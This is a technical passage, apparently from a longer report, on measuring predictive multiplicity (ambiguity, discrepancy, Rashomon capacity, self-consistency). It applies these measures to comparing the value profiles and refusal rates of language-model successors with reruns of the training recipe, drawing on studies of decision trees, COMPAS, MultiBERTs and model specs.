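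The true ambiguity could also be higher. Singh and Castillo examined only the models their search found, and they leave open whether another qualifying model would change the prediction for a given person. Adding models to a pool can raise ambiguity but cannot lower it. Average agreement can rise or fall as models are added, and in this study it was stable for samples of 5 to 25 models.

Ambiguity also counts every contested case equally, however many models dissent. An average disagreement of 9%, confined to about 30% of the people, would arise if 14 of the 78 models contradicted the other 64 about each of those people. Ambiguity would be the same if only one model had dissented each time, or if the models had split 39 to 39. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the conflict for each individual. They argue that the European Union's AI Act supports this because it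 requires developers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets.

For contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. Compared with their basic scoring systems, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged in the 2019 data from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off by arguing that the inmate suffers the consequences of an overestimate, and that doubt should favour the person facing punishment.

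### Questions with no correct answer

Both formulas compare a model with the baseline, and correct answers are used only to decide which models belong to the set. Testers can therefore select models by their capability test results and then count contradictions on value questions, though the count needs some adjustment for models that answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. The searches are harder to adapt because the exact versions work only for linear classifiers.

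The accuracy bound still holds for language models when the questions have an answer key. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Any two models with more than 60% accuracy must disagree on less than 80% of the questions, and the pairs in their study disagreed on 16% to 38%. The bound falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the questions.

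The first step of the proof fails for value questions, because two models can disagree about whether an assistant may read an employee's messages without either making an error that a test could detect. If the membership rule considers only capability, a model that gave the opposite answer to every value question could still belong to the set. The upper bound on discrepancy is then 100%, and better capability scores don't lower it. Capable models may still have similar values, but that similarity would have to come from how developers train them, and only measurement can establish it.

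A developer might reply that its published specification of how its models should behave is an answer key. This is true where the specification permits only one answer. A model that breaks the rule is then in error, and the bound applies with the rate of violations in place of the error rate. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, provide some evidence of how often specifications permit only one answer. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. On over 220,000 of these requests, at least one pair among twelve models from four companies differed significantly.

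Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 requests on which these five disagreed strongly and had three AI judges check the responses against it. For 82% of the requests, a majority of the judges found a violation or an unclear case in at least one response. For the other 18%, all five responses passed, so none could be called wrong on the basis of the specification. The judges agreed only moderately, with each pair reaching the same verdict about 70% of the time. A specification can therefore provide reference answers to some value questions, but many will remain without one.

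In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models from different developers 20 questions with checkable answers and 100 requests designed to have no correct answer. Every model got at least 19 of the 20 questions right, so no two could disagree on more than two of them, or 10%. The requests were for mildly objectionable things, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35, so they differed on 65% of the requests.

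A panel of AI models assigned these labels, and its members agreed only moderately on this set. Most of the gap came from Claude asking a clarifying question first on 60 of the requests, so the two models differed more in when they asked for clarification than in what they refused. The 65% also doesn't measure how far two runs of the same training recipe would differ, because the models came from different companies that used different recipes.

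## Measuring disagreement over probabilities and value questions

The original measures of ambiguity and discrepancy count contradictions between yes-or-no answers. These counts are enough if each model always gives the same answer to a case. But many classifiers output a probability, and a language model asked twice whether to read an employee's messages may approve the first time and refuse the second.

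Rounding a probability to yes or no can exaggerate a disagreement. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) points out that if one model puts the probability of "yes" at 49% and another at 51%, their estimates are almost identical, but a cut-off at 50% gives them opposite answers. Rounding can also hide a disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two classifiers that fit the same data about equally well and give the same yes-or-no answers, but in one case the first estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%.

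A single answer from a language model is also a random draw. If the predecessor approves in 40% of its answers to a question, two of those answers contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). If the successor approves in 50%, its answers contradict the predecessor's 50% of the time. A tester who collected one answer per question from each model and counted contradictions would hardly notice the change in approval rate.

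*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when they received the same prompt again. The mean flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, where temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A single sample misclassified 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more samples gave 98% reliability. Testers could reduce the noise by setting the temperature to zero, but each model would then give roughly its most likely answer every time, so a model that would otherwise say "yes" 49% of the time and one that would say it 51% of the time would appear to give opposite answers. It is better to sample many answers and compare the rates.

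### Ambiguity and discrepancy with a threshold

Watson-Daniels and colleagues keep both counts but change what qualifies as a conflict. A model now conflicts with the baseline on a case if their probabilities differ by at least a threshold, δ:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[|h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ]

Here h(xᵢ) is the probability that model h gives for case i, or the rate at which a language model approves. Suppose the predecessor approves in 40%, 10% and 70% of its answers to three questions. One rerun gives 52%, 12% and 71%, and another gives 43%, 11% and 55%. With δ at 10 points, the first rerun differs from the predecessor by at least δ only on the first question, and the second rerun only on the third, so ambiguity is two-thirds and discrepancy is one-third. With δ at 15 points, only the second rerun's 15-point difference counts, and both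 measures are one-third. With δ at 20 points, both are zero.

The two measures can differ widely on real data. With a 1% tolerance and a 20-point threshold, ambiguity on a dataset about apnea was 95.8% and discrepancy was 1.2%. For almost everyone in the data, some nearly optimal model would change the risk estimate by at least 20 points, but no single model would do this for more than about one person in 80. Ambiguity was 35.3% and discrepancy 3.6% for breast cancer, and 51.4% and 5.4% for rearrest.

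Both measures still reduce each case to a yes or no, namely whether the change reached δ. The viable prediction range keeps the size and direction of the change by recording the lowest and highest probability that any member of the set gives:

V(xᵢ) = [minₕ h(xᵢ), maxₕ h(xᵢ)]

If the predecessor approves in 40% of its answers and three reruns approve in 34%, 38% and 47%, the range is 34% to 47%. Ranges can be very wide even when only the seed varies. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 neural networks on the COMPAS data with different seeds and kept those with nearly the lowest loss. The remaining networks gave one 49-year-old defendant scores from 0.27 to 0.89. A range may include values that no good model produces, and training more models can widen it but not narrow it.

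Testers can also compare the models with each other instead of with a baseline. Apicella and colleagues count a case as ambiguous if any two models in the set give different answers. With a threshold, a question is ambiguous if the highest and lowest probabilities in the set are at least δ apart. The reruns at 34% and 47% are 13 points apart, so the question is ambiguous at a 10-point threshold, although neither rerun differs from the predecessor's answer by as much as 10 points.

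Frohnapfel and colleagues use the term "δ-ambiguity" differently, with δ as a share of models. For each case, they compute a conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority. A 7–3 split gives 0.3, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. Their δ-ambiguity is the share of cases with a conflict ratio above δ. An ambiguity of 20% at δ = 0.1 could therefore mean that at least one model's predicted probability moved by 10 points on a fifth of the cases, or that more than a tenth of the models were in the minority on a fifth of the cases. Anyone who reports such a figure needs to specify which definition of δ they used.

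### Rashomon capacity

A single approval rate is not enough if a model can approve, refuse or ask a clarifying question. Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity compares the models' whole lists of probabilities for one case. It runs from 1, when all the models give the same probabilities, to the number of possible answers, c. The formula is

capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w, min over q, of Σₕ wₕ D(h(xᵢ) ‖ q)

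and D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights w set how much each model counts and add up to 1. For given weights, q is the distribution that is closest to the models on average. C is the largest average distance from q that any choice of weights can produce.

In information theory, the same quantity is called channel capacity. If someone picks a model at random according to the weights and shows you one of its answers, C is the most information, in bits, that you can gain on average about which model gave it. If all the models behave alike, you learn nothing, so C is 0 and the Rashomon capacity is 1. If each of three possible answers has a model that always gives it, you can identify the model from its answer, and the Rashomon capacity is 3.

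For the models at 49% and 51%, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.0002. Rounding their answers to "no" and "yes" first gives a capacity of 2. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both versions, because scores and decisions can give different impressions of how models conflict.

Even a large disagreement can produce a capacity that looks small. Two models that give 10% and 85% have a capacity of only about 1.37, and Hsu and Calmon warn that a capacity above 1.1 may be a significant difference. The predecessor and successor, at 40% and 50%, have a capacity of about 1.005. If a model's rate of helping with something dangerous rises from 0.1% to 1%, the capacity is about 1.002, although the behaviour has become ten times as common. A tester who looked only for high capacities would miss both changes.

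Hsu and Calmon also proved that when a question has c possible answers, at most c models determine the capacity for a case, however many models are in the set. With two possible answers, these are the models at the two ends of the viable prediction range, so the capacity adds no information to the range. The capacity is more useful for questions with three or more possible answers, where there is no single lowest and highest prediction.

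### Self-consistency

All the measures so far, apart from the conflict ratio, can turn on a single unusual model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead measure self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process agree on a case. If B₀ of B models answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes", the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

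Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree. Ten models form 45 pairs. If seven answer "yes" and three "no", 21 pairs disagree and 24 agree, so self-consistency is 0.53. With 101 models and one dissenter, it is 0.98, whereas ambiguity would count that case in full. Self-consistency therefore depends on how often training produces each answer, which is not part of the definition of the Rashomon set.

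Cooper and colleagues retrained their models on random resamples of the training data, so their figures include the effect of changing the examples. For 101 random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) on the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the predictions for them were close to a coin toss, even though the average gap in error rates between racial groups was fairly small. The self-consistency formula doesn't use the correct answer, so testers can apply it to value questions. They can also apply it to reruns that differ only in their seeds.

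Measuring how often models' answers agree requires an adjustment when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If every rerun approved in 40% of its answers, single answers from two reruns would agree only 52% of the time, and the reruns would look inconsistent even though their approval rates were identical. Testers can correct for this by also measuring how often two answers from the same rerun agree. For any two models, the average agreement within each model exceeds the agreement between them by the square of the difference in their approval rates. With rates of 40% and 50%, the excess is 0.01 (0.51 against 0.50). An excess that small is hard to estimate and easy to overlook, so comparing the approval rates directly is usually clearer.

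### What goes into a value profile

The entries of a value profile replace the probabilities in these formulas. For a question with two possible answers, the entry is the approval rate. For a question with more than two, it is a set of shares, one for each answer, that add up to 100%.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built profiles of this kind to follow models through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five free-text answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it. The researchers averaged these estimates over the answers and over the 50 questions on each topic.

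One of their results shows why the neutral share needs its own entry. After direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a model's support on the abortion questions rose by 7 points, its opposition rose by 6, and its neutral share fell by 13. A score of support minus opposition would have moved by only one point. If testers count a departure whenever any of the three shares moves by at least δ, they can detect this change with a 10-point threshold.

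Coding free text introduces its own errors. For example, a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" must be coded as opposition to immigration. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Suppose a coder misreads 8% of approvals as refusals and 8% of refusals as approvals. True approval rates of 40% and 50% would then be measured as 41.6% and 50%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 8.4.

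Errors that affect only one of the models are more serious. Suppose a successor often discusses at length how one might read the messages before declining, and the coder mistakes 10% of its refusals for approvals. If both models actually approve in 40% of their answers, the successor's measured approval rate is 46%. Testers should therefore use the same coder and instructions for every model and check the error rate separately for each.

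The threshold δ must be large enough that sampling alone rarely produces a difference of that size. If two identical models each answered every question 100 times, a 5-point threshold would flag nearly half of the questions with rates near 50%, but with 10,000 answers per question it would flag almost none.

The right threshold δ also depends on the consequences of the change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues leave the choice to the user, since the difference that matters for a medical decision may not be the one that matters for predicting rearrest. Using one threshold for a whole value profile is probably a mistake. A 10-point threshold may suit a question about how bluntly to criticise a user's essay, but it would miss a rise from 0.1% to 1% in how often a model helps with a dangerous request, which would mean 9,000 more harmful answers over a million such requests. Testers can set a separate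 threshold for each question and collect more answers where the threshold is small.

### Comparing rankings of values

Some researchers have models choose between two values at a time and fit a ranking to the choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength, θ. The chance that the model favours value A over value B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Tim fitted such rankings to 43,960 questions from Zhang and colleagues' study of value conflicts. The questions covered 3,302 values, and an AI grader had scored each answer from 0 to 6 on each of the two values in conflict. The fit corrected for questions whose wording favoured one side.

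Testers can compare models by the choices their strengths predict, but not by the strengths themselves, because adding the same number to every θ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4 both ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the difference in strength was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4. By the formula, GPT-4.1-mini would favour dramatic craft about 85% of the time and Grok-4 about 99.9%. These predicted rates can go into a value profile like any others, and the two models differ on this entry by 15 points.

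Another option is to compare only the order of the values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that rates 16 values by how often a model favours them in 3,000 dilemmas, converts the ratings to ranks, and compares these with the ranks the model gives when asked about the values in the abstract. A predecessor's ranks could be compared with a successor's in the same way. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if the two models order six pairs differently, they disagree on 5% of them. Comparing order has the same weakness as rounding 49% and 51%, because a tiny change can swap two nearly tied values.

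A ranking is also less reliable when the fitted strengths predict outcomes poorly. When Tim held back a tenth of the questions, the fitted strengths predicted the outcome for 88.1% of them with Grok-4 but only 62.4% with o4-mini, where guessing would get 50%. If a successor to o4-mini produced a different ranking, that might be only weak evidence about its values. The method assumes that preferences are transitive (a model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C) and that they don't depend on context. Both assumptions may be false for language models. In a small test with longer conversations, the rankings predicted which of two models would lean further towards a value, but only for some pairs of models.

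### Ten value questions

Suppose a value profile has ten questions, and testers have chosen a threshold for each. They rerun the predecessor's training recipe three times and note the questions on which each resulting model differs from the predecessor by at least the threshold. They then compare two possible successors, X and Y, with the predecessor in the same way.

| Model | Questions on which it departs | Share of questions |
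|---|---|---|
| Rerun A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Rerun B | 2, 3 | 20% |
| Rerun C | 4 | 10% |
| Successor X | 1, 3, 4 | 30% |
| Successor Y | 9 | 10% |

On each of questions 1 to 4, at least one rerun differs, so ambiguity is 40%. No rerun differs on more than two questions, so discrepancy is 20%. In their work on model updates, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term "churn" for the share of questions on which a successor differs.

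Successor X changed on 30% of the questions, more than the discrepancy of 20%, which is the most that any rerun changed. But reruns also changed on each of the same questions (A on question 1, B on question 3 and C on question 4). Successor Y changed on only one question, as few as the most stable rerun, but no rerun changed on that question. A tester who looked only at discrepancy would therefore investigate X and pass Y.

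Adding successor X to the set raises discrepancy to 30% and leaves ambiguity at 40%. Adding Y instead raises ambiguity to 50% and leaves discrepancy at 20%. Discrepancy is the right measure of how much a successor has changed, but finding where it has changed requires the list of questions behind the ambiguity figure. That list matters more than the percentage, since no one could tell from the 40% alone that question 9 was among the stable ones.

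A precedent on the same question can still mislead, because the rerun may have changed in the opposite direction from the successor. Suppose the predecessor approves in 40% of its answers to question 1, rerun A in 25% and successor X in 55%. A and X both differ from the predecessor by 15 points, but A approves less often and X more often. The viable prediction range shows this difference, because 55% is above the approval rates of the predecessor and all its reruns. The precedents for X's three changes also come from three different reruns, and no single rerun made all three. With only three reruns, these comparisons can't establish whether chance could explain either successor's changes. That requires a statistical test and usually more reruns.

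### The choice of questions

Every figure in the example depends on which ten questions the testers wrote, and a different set could change the figures even if the models stayed the same. Suppose the testers had included five more versions of question 9, and Y departed on all of them while the reruns departed on none. Y would then depart on 6 of 15 questions, or 40%, and discrepancy among the reruns would fall to 13%. If the testers had left question 9 out, Y would look identical to the predecessor. If they had added 90 questions on which no model ever changes, ambiguity would be 4% and discrepancy 2%.

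Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that the choice of questions had a large effect. They post-trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. On questions that the training had covered in different wording, the models favoured the side that was more common in training by more than its share of the data. On questions that the training had not covered, the answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Both results held whether Liu and colleagues used only each model's likeliest answer or its full probabilities, so the choice of questions mattered more here than the scoring method.

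They had also kept only questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. That suits a study of which group a model agrees with, but a value profile built only from contested questions would overstate how much a model's answers vary in general. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked several models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The models were fairly consistent when the questions were reworded or translated, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The study compared a model's answers to related questions, not to reruns of the same question, but it suggests that a profile full of controversial topics will be noisier.

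The formulas above give each question the same weight, 1/n. Testers can choose other weights that add up to 1, but they then have to decide what the weights represent. Weighting by how often users raise a subject would make everyday advice dominate the result, and a question about helping with a weapon would barely affect it. Weighting by possible harm would make the weapon question dominate instead. If question 9 carried half the total weight and the other nine split the rest equally, Y's share would be 50% and X's about 17%, which would reverse the order of the two successors.

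The weights reflect what the testers care about, so no formula can determine them. A company that chose its questions or weights after seeing the successor's answers could make the change look large or small. To guard against this, a company can fix the questions and weights before it trains the successor, and publish the change on each question so that others can apply different weights.

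## Finding other members of the set

Ambiguity, discrepancy and the viable prediction range all depend on the most extreme members of the Rashomon set, so an analyst who has found only some members will usually underestimate all three measures. A program can find every member for a few simple classes of model. Nobody knows how to do that for neural networks, so researchers sample members instead, and each sampling method misses different ones.

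### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a case, and each path ends in a leaf, which gives the answer. A sparse tree has few leaves. Even with only ten features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one at a time. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best score. The score is the tree's error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf.

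The program saves time by rejecting trees before finishing them. Suppose the best score is 0.35 and the tolerance is 10%, so the cut-off is 0.385, and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. A half-built tree has four leaves, and its final leaves misclassify 35% of the cases. Its score can't fall below 0.39 even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, so the program drops it and every tree that could grow from it. TreeFARMS raises this minimum by looking for people with identical features but different outcomes, since any tree must get some of them wrong.

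With loose settings on the COMPAS data, the set contained 10¹² trees. There are only about as many possible error rates as training cases, so huge numbers of trees have the same score, and the program saves memory by storing them in groups. If the set is still too large, the program can draw trees at random, with an equal chance for each.

Ordinary methods find few of the decision trees in a Rashomon set. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in the set in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples plausible trees found 488 distinct ones, and methods that fit trees to random subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods weren't good enough to belong to the set.

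A search can reject a partial tree early because each case falls in exactly one leaf, so the errors in a finished leaf remain whatever the rest of the tree looks like. In a neural network, almost any weight can affect the answer to any case. Fixing only some of the weights gives no useful lower bound on the error, because the remaining weights could still correct the mistakes. The weights also vary continuously, so there is no finite list of networks to search.

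### Retraining with new seeds

The simplest way to look for other members of the set is to retrain with new seeds. This works for any kind of model, but each retrained model requires a full training run. Retraining also misses any good model that training rarely or never reaches.

How much the models differ depends on which random choices the seeds control. A September 2026 study by Apicella and colleagues found more disagreement among networks with different starting weights, most clearly on three tabular datasets. On those datasets, varying the starting weights, data order and dropout together gave much the same result as varying the starting weights alone, which suggests that the starting weights caused most of the disagreement.

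On two image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. Ambiguity reached about 50% on the dataset of small colour photographs and was typically below 20% on the dataset of clothing pictures. The image networks also had a different architecture from the tabular ones, so the study doesn't show whether the images or the architecture made the difference.

Apicella and colleagues also checked how many networks they needed to estimate the share that qualified for the set. The estimate typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points with ten networks and 3 points with 100. Few developers could afford to repeat the full training of a large language model even ten times.

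### Resampling the data

Analysts can also vary the training data, usually by bootstrapping. They draw examples at random from the original data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and train a new model on each draw. Each model again needs its own training run, which takes less compute if the draw is smaller than the original dataset.

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying only the seed and settings such as tree depth. The trees still gave similar predictions on many of the random cases. A set of only 200 trees, each trained on 800 examples drawn from the same 8,000, disagreed far more. Resampling the training data also increased the measured disagreement in nearly all of their tests on real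 data, which covered five kinds of model, including neural networks.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of collecting models on a dataset of hospital patients. In one simulation, each model ranked 1,000 patients by risk of chronic illness in the following year, and the hospital enrolled the top 250 in a care programme.

| Source of variation | Good models | Different lists of 250 patients |
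|---|---|---|
| Subsets of the features | 1,386 | 734 |
| Resampled training data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Order of the training data | 835 | 184 |
| Perturbed weights | 1,000 | 26 |

A thousand networks with perturbed weights produced only 26 different lists, while every network trained on resampled data produced a different one. But two lists count as different if they disagree about even one patient, and two lists from the same method typically matched on about 95% of patients. The figure for data order may also be low because Jain and colleagues saved a network after each pass through the data and counted these snapshots as separate models. This takes less computation than separate reruns but probably gives more similar networks.

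Resampling tends to produce too much variation for comparing a predecessor with its successor, since it changes the training examples as well as the seed. The excess is larger with small draws, because a model trained on a tenth of the examples depends more on which ones it gets. A resampled range shows how much the answers depend on the particular examples the developers collected. If testers treated that range as the range for reruns, they could miss a real change.

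### Changing the weights of a trained model

Analysts can alter a trained network instead of training new ones from scratch. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from Hsu and Calmon, starts with a trained network, one case and one possible answer. It shifts the weights in small steps that make the answer more likely, and stops when the network's performance has fallen as far as the tolerance allows. Repeating this for every case and every answer produces networks near the edge of the Rashomon set.

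Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, found that this method revealed more disagreement than retraining did. On the four datasets where they timed it, it took roughly 20 to 40 times as long per model as retraining. The networks had a single hidden layer and were quick to train. For a language model, this method would probably be faster than retraining, since a short round of extra training takes far less computation than repeating pretraining.

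The search starts from one network, so it may never reach a good network with very different weights. It also targets the prediction for one case at a time, without trying to change the others. This may be why the perturbed networks in the hospital study produced so few different lists, since the study perturbed them using one set of patients and then had them rank another.

Hsu, Li and colleagues' own method applies dropout to a network that has already been trained. Each random draw sets a few weights to zero, or multiplies all the weights by random numbers close to 1, and the result counts as a new model if its performance stays within the tolerance. On their six datasets, producing a model this way was about 30 to 300 times faster than retraining, because it involves no further training. At the same loss in performance, the dropout models mostly disagreed more than the retrained ones.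 On two of the datasets, retraining had found almost no ambiguity.

The noise has to be small. For a feed-forward network with K layers, they prove a limit on how much the loss is likely to rise, and the limit includes the factor

(mα + 1)ᴷ − 1

where m is the width of the widest layer and α is the variance of the random multipliers. If mα is 0.01, this factor is about 0.02 for two layers and 1.7 for a hundred, so a deeper network needs gentler noise for the same guarantee. Gentler noise also keeps the new models closer to the original. Hsu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that with very large networks, dropout may explore only the original's neighbourhood and find less disagreement than retraining. They suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each of the results. The method also requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

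### How much a convenient sample can miss

A large sample of models can still lack variety. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data and found an ambiguity of 10%, whereas exact search found 44%. The regressions all minimised the same kind of loss on the same examples and differed only in the strength of two penalties on the coefficients. The exact search could adjust all 18 coefficients and the constant term in any way that kept the error within one point of the baseline's.

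In February 2026, Frohnapfel and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result. On another version of the COMPAS data, a sample of 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, close to the true value of 52% given by TreeFARMS's complete list of more than 2 million trees.

This is compatible with Xin and colleagues' finding that ordinary methods reach only a small fraction of the set, because Xin and colleagues counted trees, while Frohnapfel and colleagues counted people. A sparse tree gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, so a single tree that differs from the others can make a whole group of cases ambiguous. A few hundred varied trees may therefore reveal most of the ambiguous cases that the full set would reveal.

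The sample's variety probably explains much of the contrast with the regressions. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained each tree on a random draw one-fifth the size of the training data, and varied its depth, splitting rule and seed. They also used a tolerance of five points, on a score that penalized leaves, while Marx and colleagues allowed one point of error. A small sample seems most likely to be enough when the models are simple and the analyst varies both the data and the settings. When every model comes from the same data and nearly the same procedure, adding hundreds more may reveal very little.

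Frohnapfel and colleagues compared only measures of ambiguity, so their result doesn't show that a small sample estimates discrepancy accurately. Discrepancy depends on the single most extreme model, which random sampling could easily miss. For neural networks, there is no complete list of models to check either measure against.

The comparison also shows that a complete list isn't always the better guide. The sample gave higher figures than the full list on two datasets and lower ones on a third when the count included only people for whom a sizeable minority of the trees made a different prediction from the rest. TreeFARMS counts every good tree once, however unlikely ordinary training is to produce it, while the sample contains more of the trees that training tends to produce. The sample is therefore the better guide to what the next training run will produce.

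### Stand-ins for rerunning a language model

A full rerun of a large language model is usually too expensive just for a comparison. If testers repeat only the post-training, they will underestimate the variation between full reruns by an amount that depends on how much of it comes from pretraining. If the two stages contribute independently, their variances add. Suppose pretraining alone would give approval rates a standard deviation of 4 points and post-training alone 3 points. Full reruns would then have a standard deviation of 5 points (the square root of 16 + 9), but post-training reruns would show only 3, and testers would raise too many false alarms. Testers have to measure the real sizes of the two contributions, as the next section discusses. Apicella and colleagues' results on tabular data give some reason for concern, because networks disagreed less when they all had the same starting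 weights, as post-training reruns do.

If the company built the successor by post-training the same pretrained model as before, repeating only the post-training gives the right comparison, because pretraining can't explain any difference between the two models.

Training adapters takes even less compute. Developers train a small set of extra weights and leave the original model's weights unchanged. Adapter runs omit the variation from pretraining and from adjusting the full set of weights, so they probably understate the spread of answers. They might not, because replacing full post-training with adapters changes the training recipe. This change could also shift the average answer, so testers should compare adapter runs with other adapter runs and not with a fully post-trained successor.

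Testers can also avoid extra training by using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers routinely save during a training run, and measuring how much the answers vary among the last few. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared variation among late checkpoints with variation between runs, using 20 language models with a billion weights each. Ten of the models differed in their starting weights and ten in the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more among late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

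The spread between checkpoints can correlate strongly with the spread between runs and still differ from it in size. If scores varied three times as much between runs as between checkpoints on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but the checkpoint figure would be three times too small. Late checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so they probably understate the spread between runs. They can also overstate it if the answers are still drifting steadily near the end of training, because the drift gets counted as random variation. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the correlation may not hold for value questions. A developer could check by training a small model several times and comparing the two spreads on the value questions.

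Small models can also stand in for the large one, since developers can more easily rerun them many times. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million to 750 million weights to predict which of two pretraining datasets would give a better model with a billion weights. The predictions were more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise. However, a small model could correctly predict which dataset scores higher and still misestimate the spread between seeds. Small models miss any variation that appears only in larger ones, and they could overestimate or underestimate the spread. A small model that can barely handle a question about workplace privacy might answer it erratically from run to run, or might give the same stock reply every time. Even two or three reruns at full size would help to show whether the small models' spread is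 about right.

### Typical models and worst cases

Rerunning a training recipe shows what kind of model it typically produces, while a directed search, such as weight perturbation, looks for the worst model that still passes the tests. Suppose the models from 20 reruns of the predecessor's recipe approve of reading the employee's messages in 36% to 44% of their answers. Testers then train a copy of the predecessor to approve as often as possible without failing any capability test, and it reaches 95%. The successor approves in 50% of its answers, which is above the range of the reruns but below the rate found by the search.

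The successor is outside the range of the reruns. If the testers added the specially trained copy to the comparison, the range would stretch from 36% to 95%, and the successor would fall inside it. A company could excuse almost any change in values this way, because searching harder for extreme models widens the range.

An auditor needs the directed search to find out whether the release tests would stop a model that readily approves of spying. The copy at 95% shows that the capability tests would not stop it. The 20 reruns can't settle this. If one run in 20 produced such a model, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 reruns, and the reruns would not include a model that someone had deliberately trained to approve.

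A directed search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. For linear classifiers and sparse trees, exact methods can prove that no good model gives a particular answer. But a search over neural networks may find nothing because it stopped too early or started in the wrong place.

Resampled data and dropout don't serve either purpose well, because they produce neither ordinary reruns nor the most extreme models that would pass. They are more useful as a first check, which takes little compute, of which value questions good models can disagree on. Testers can then focus their reruns on those questions.

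## How far values and refusals vary between reruns

Few research groups have rerun a training recipe to study how a model's values vary. They either repeated pretraining with small models or started from the same larger pretrained model each time and repeated only a short round of further training. Their results still give a rough idea of how far a successor could differ from its predecessor by chance.

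### Early reruns of pretraining

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, for *The MultiBERTs* (2021). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their data. The researchers then trained each copy further on standard language tests, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On all but one of the ordinary classification tests, copies with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer in about 90% of cases or more. On the remaining test they agreed in 73% of cases, but copies that shared a pretraining seed agreed in only 74%.

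The pretraining seed mattered more when the test cases were unlike the training examples. On a set of sentence pairs written to catch models that rely on shortcuts, models with the same pretraining seed agreed 88% of the time, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed 82% of the time.

The copies differed most in gender bias. Sellam and colleagues used each copy as the base of a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the program's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the real share of women in that occupation. Accuracy hardly changed from copy to copy, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A developer who chose a copy by its accuracy could therefore have ended up with almost no stereotyping or a great deal.

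Part of that range came from training the pronoun program, which Sellam and colleagues did five times for each copy. The five-run averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the copies, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if pretraining had made no difference. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so differences between pretraining runs account for roughly four-fifths of the variance in the averages.

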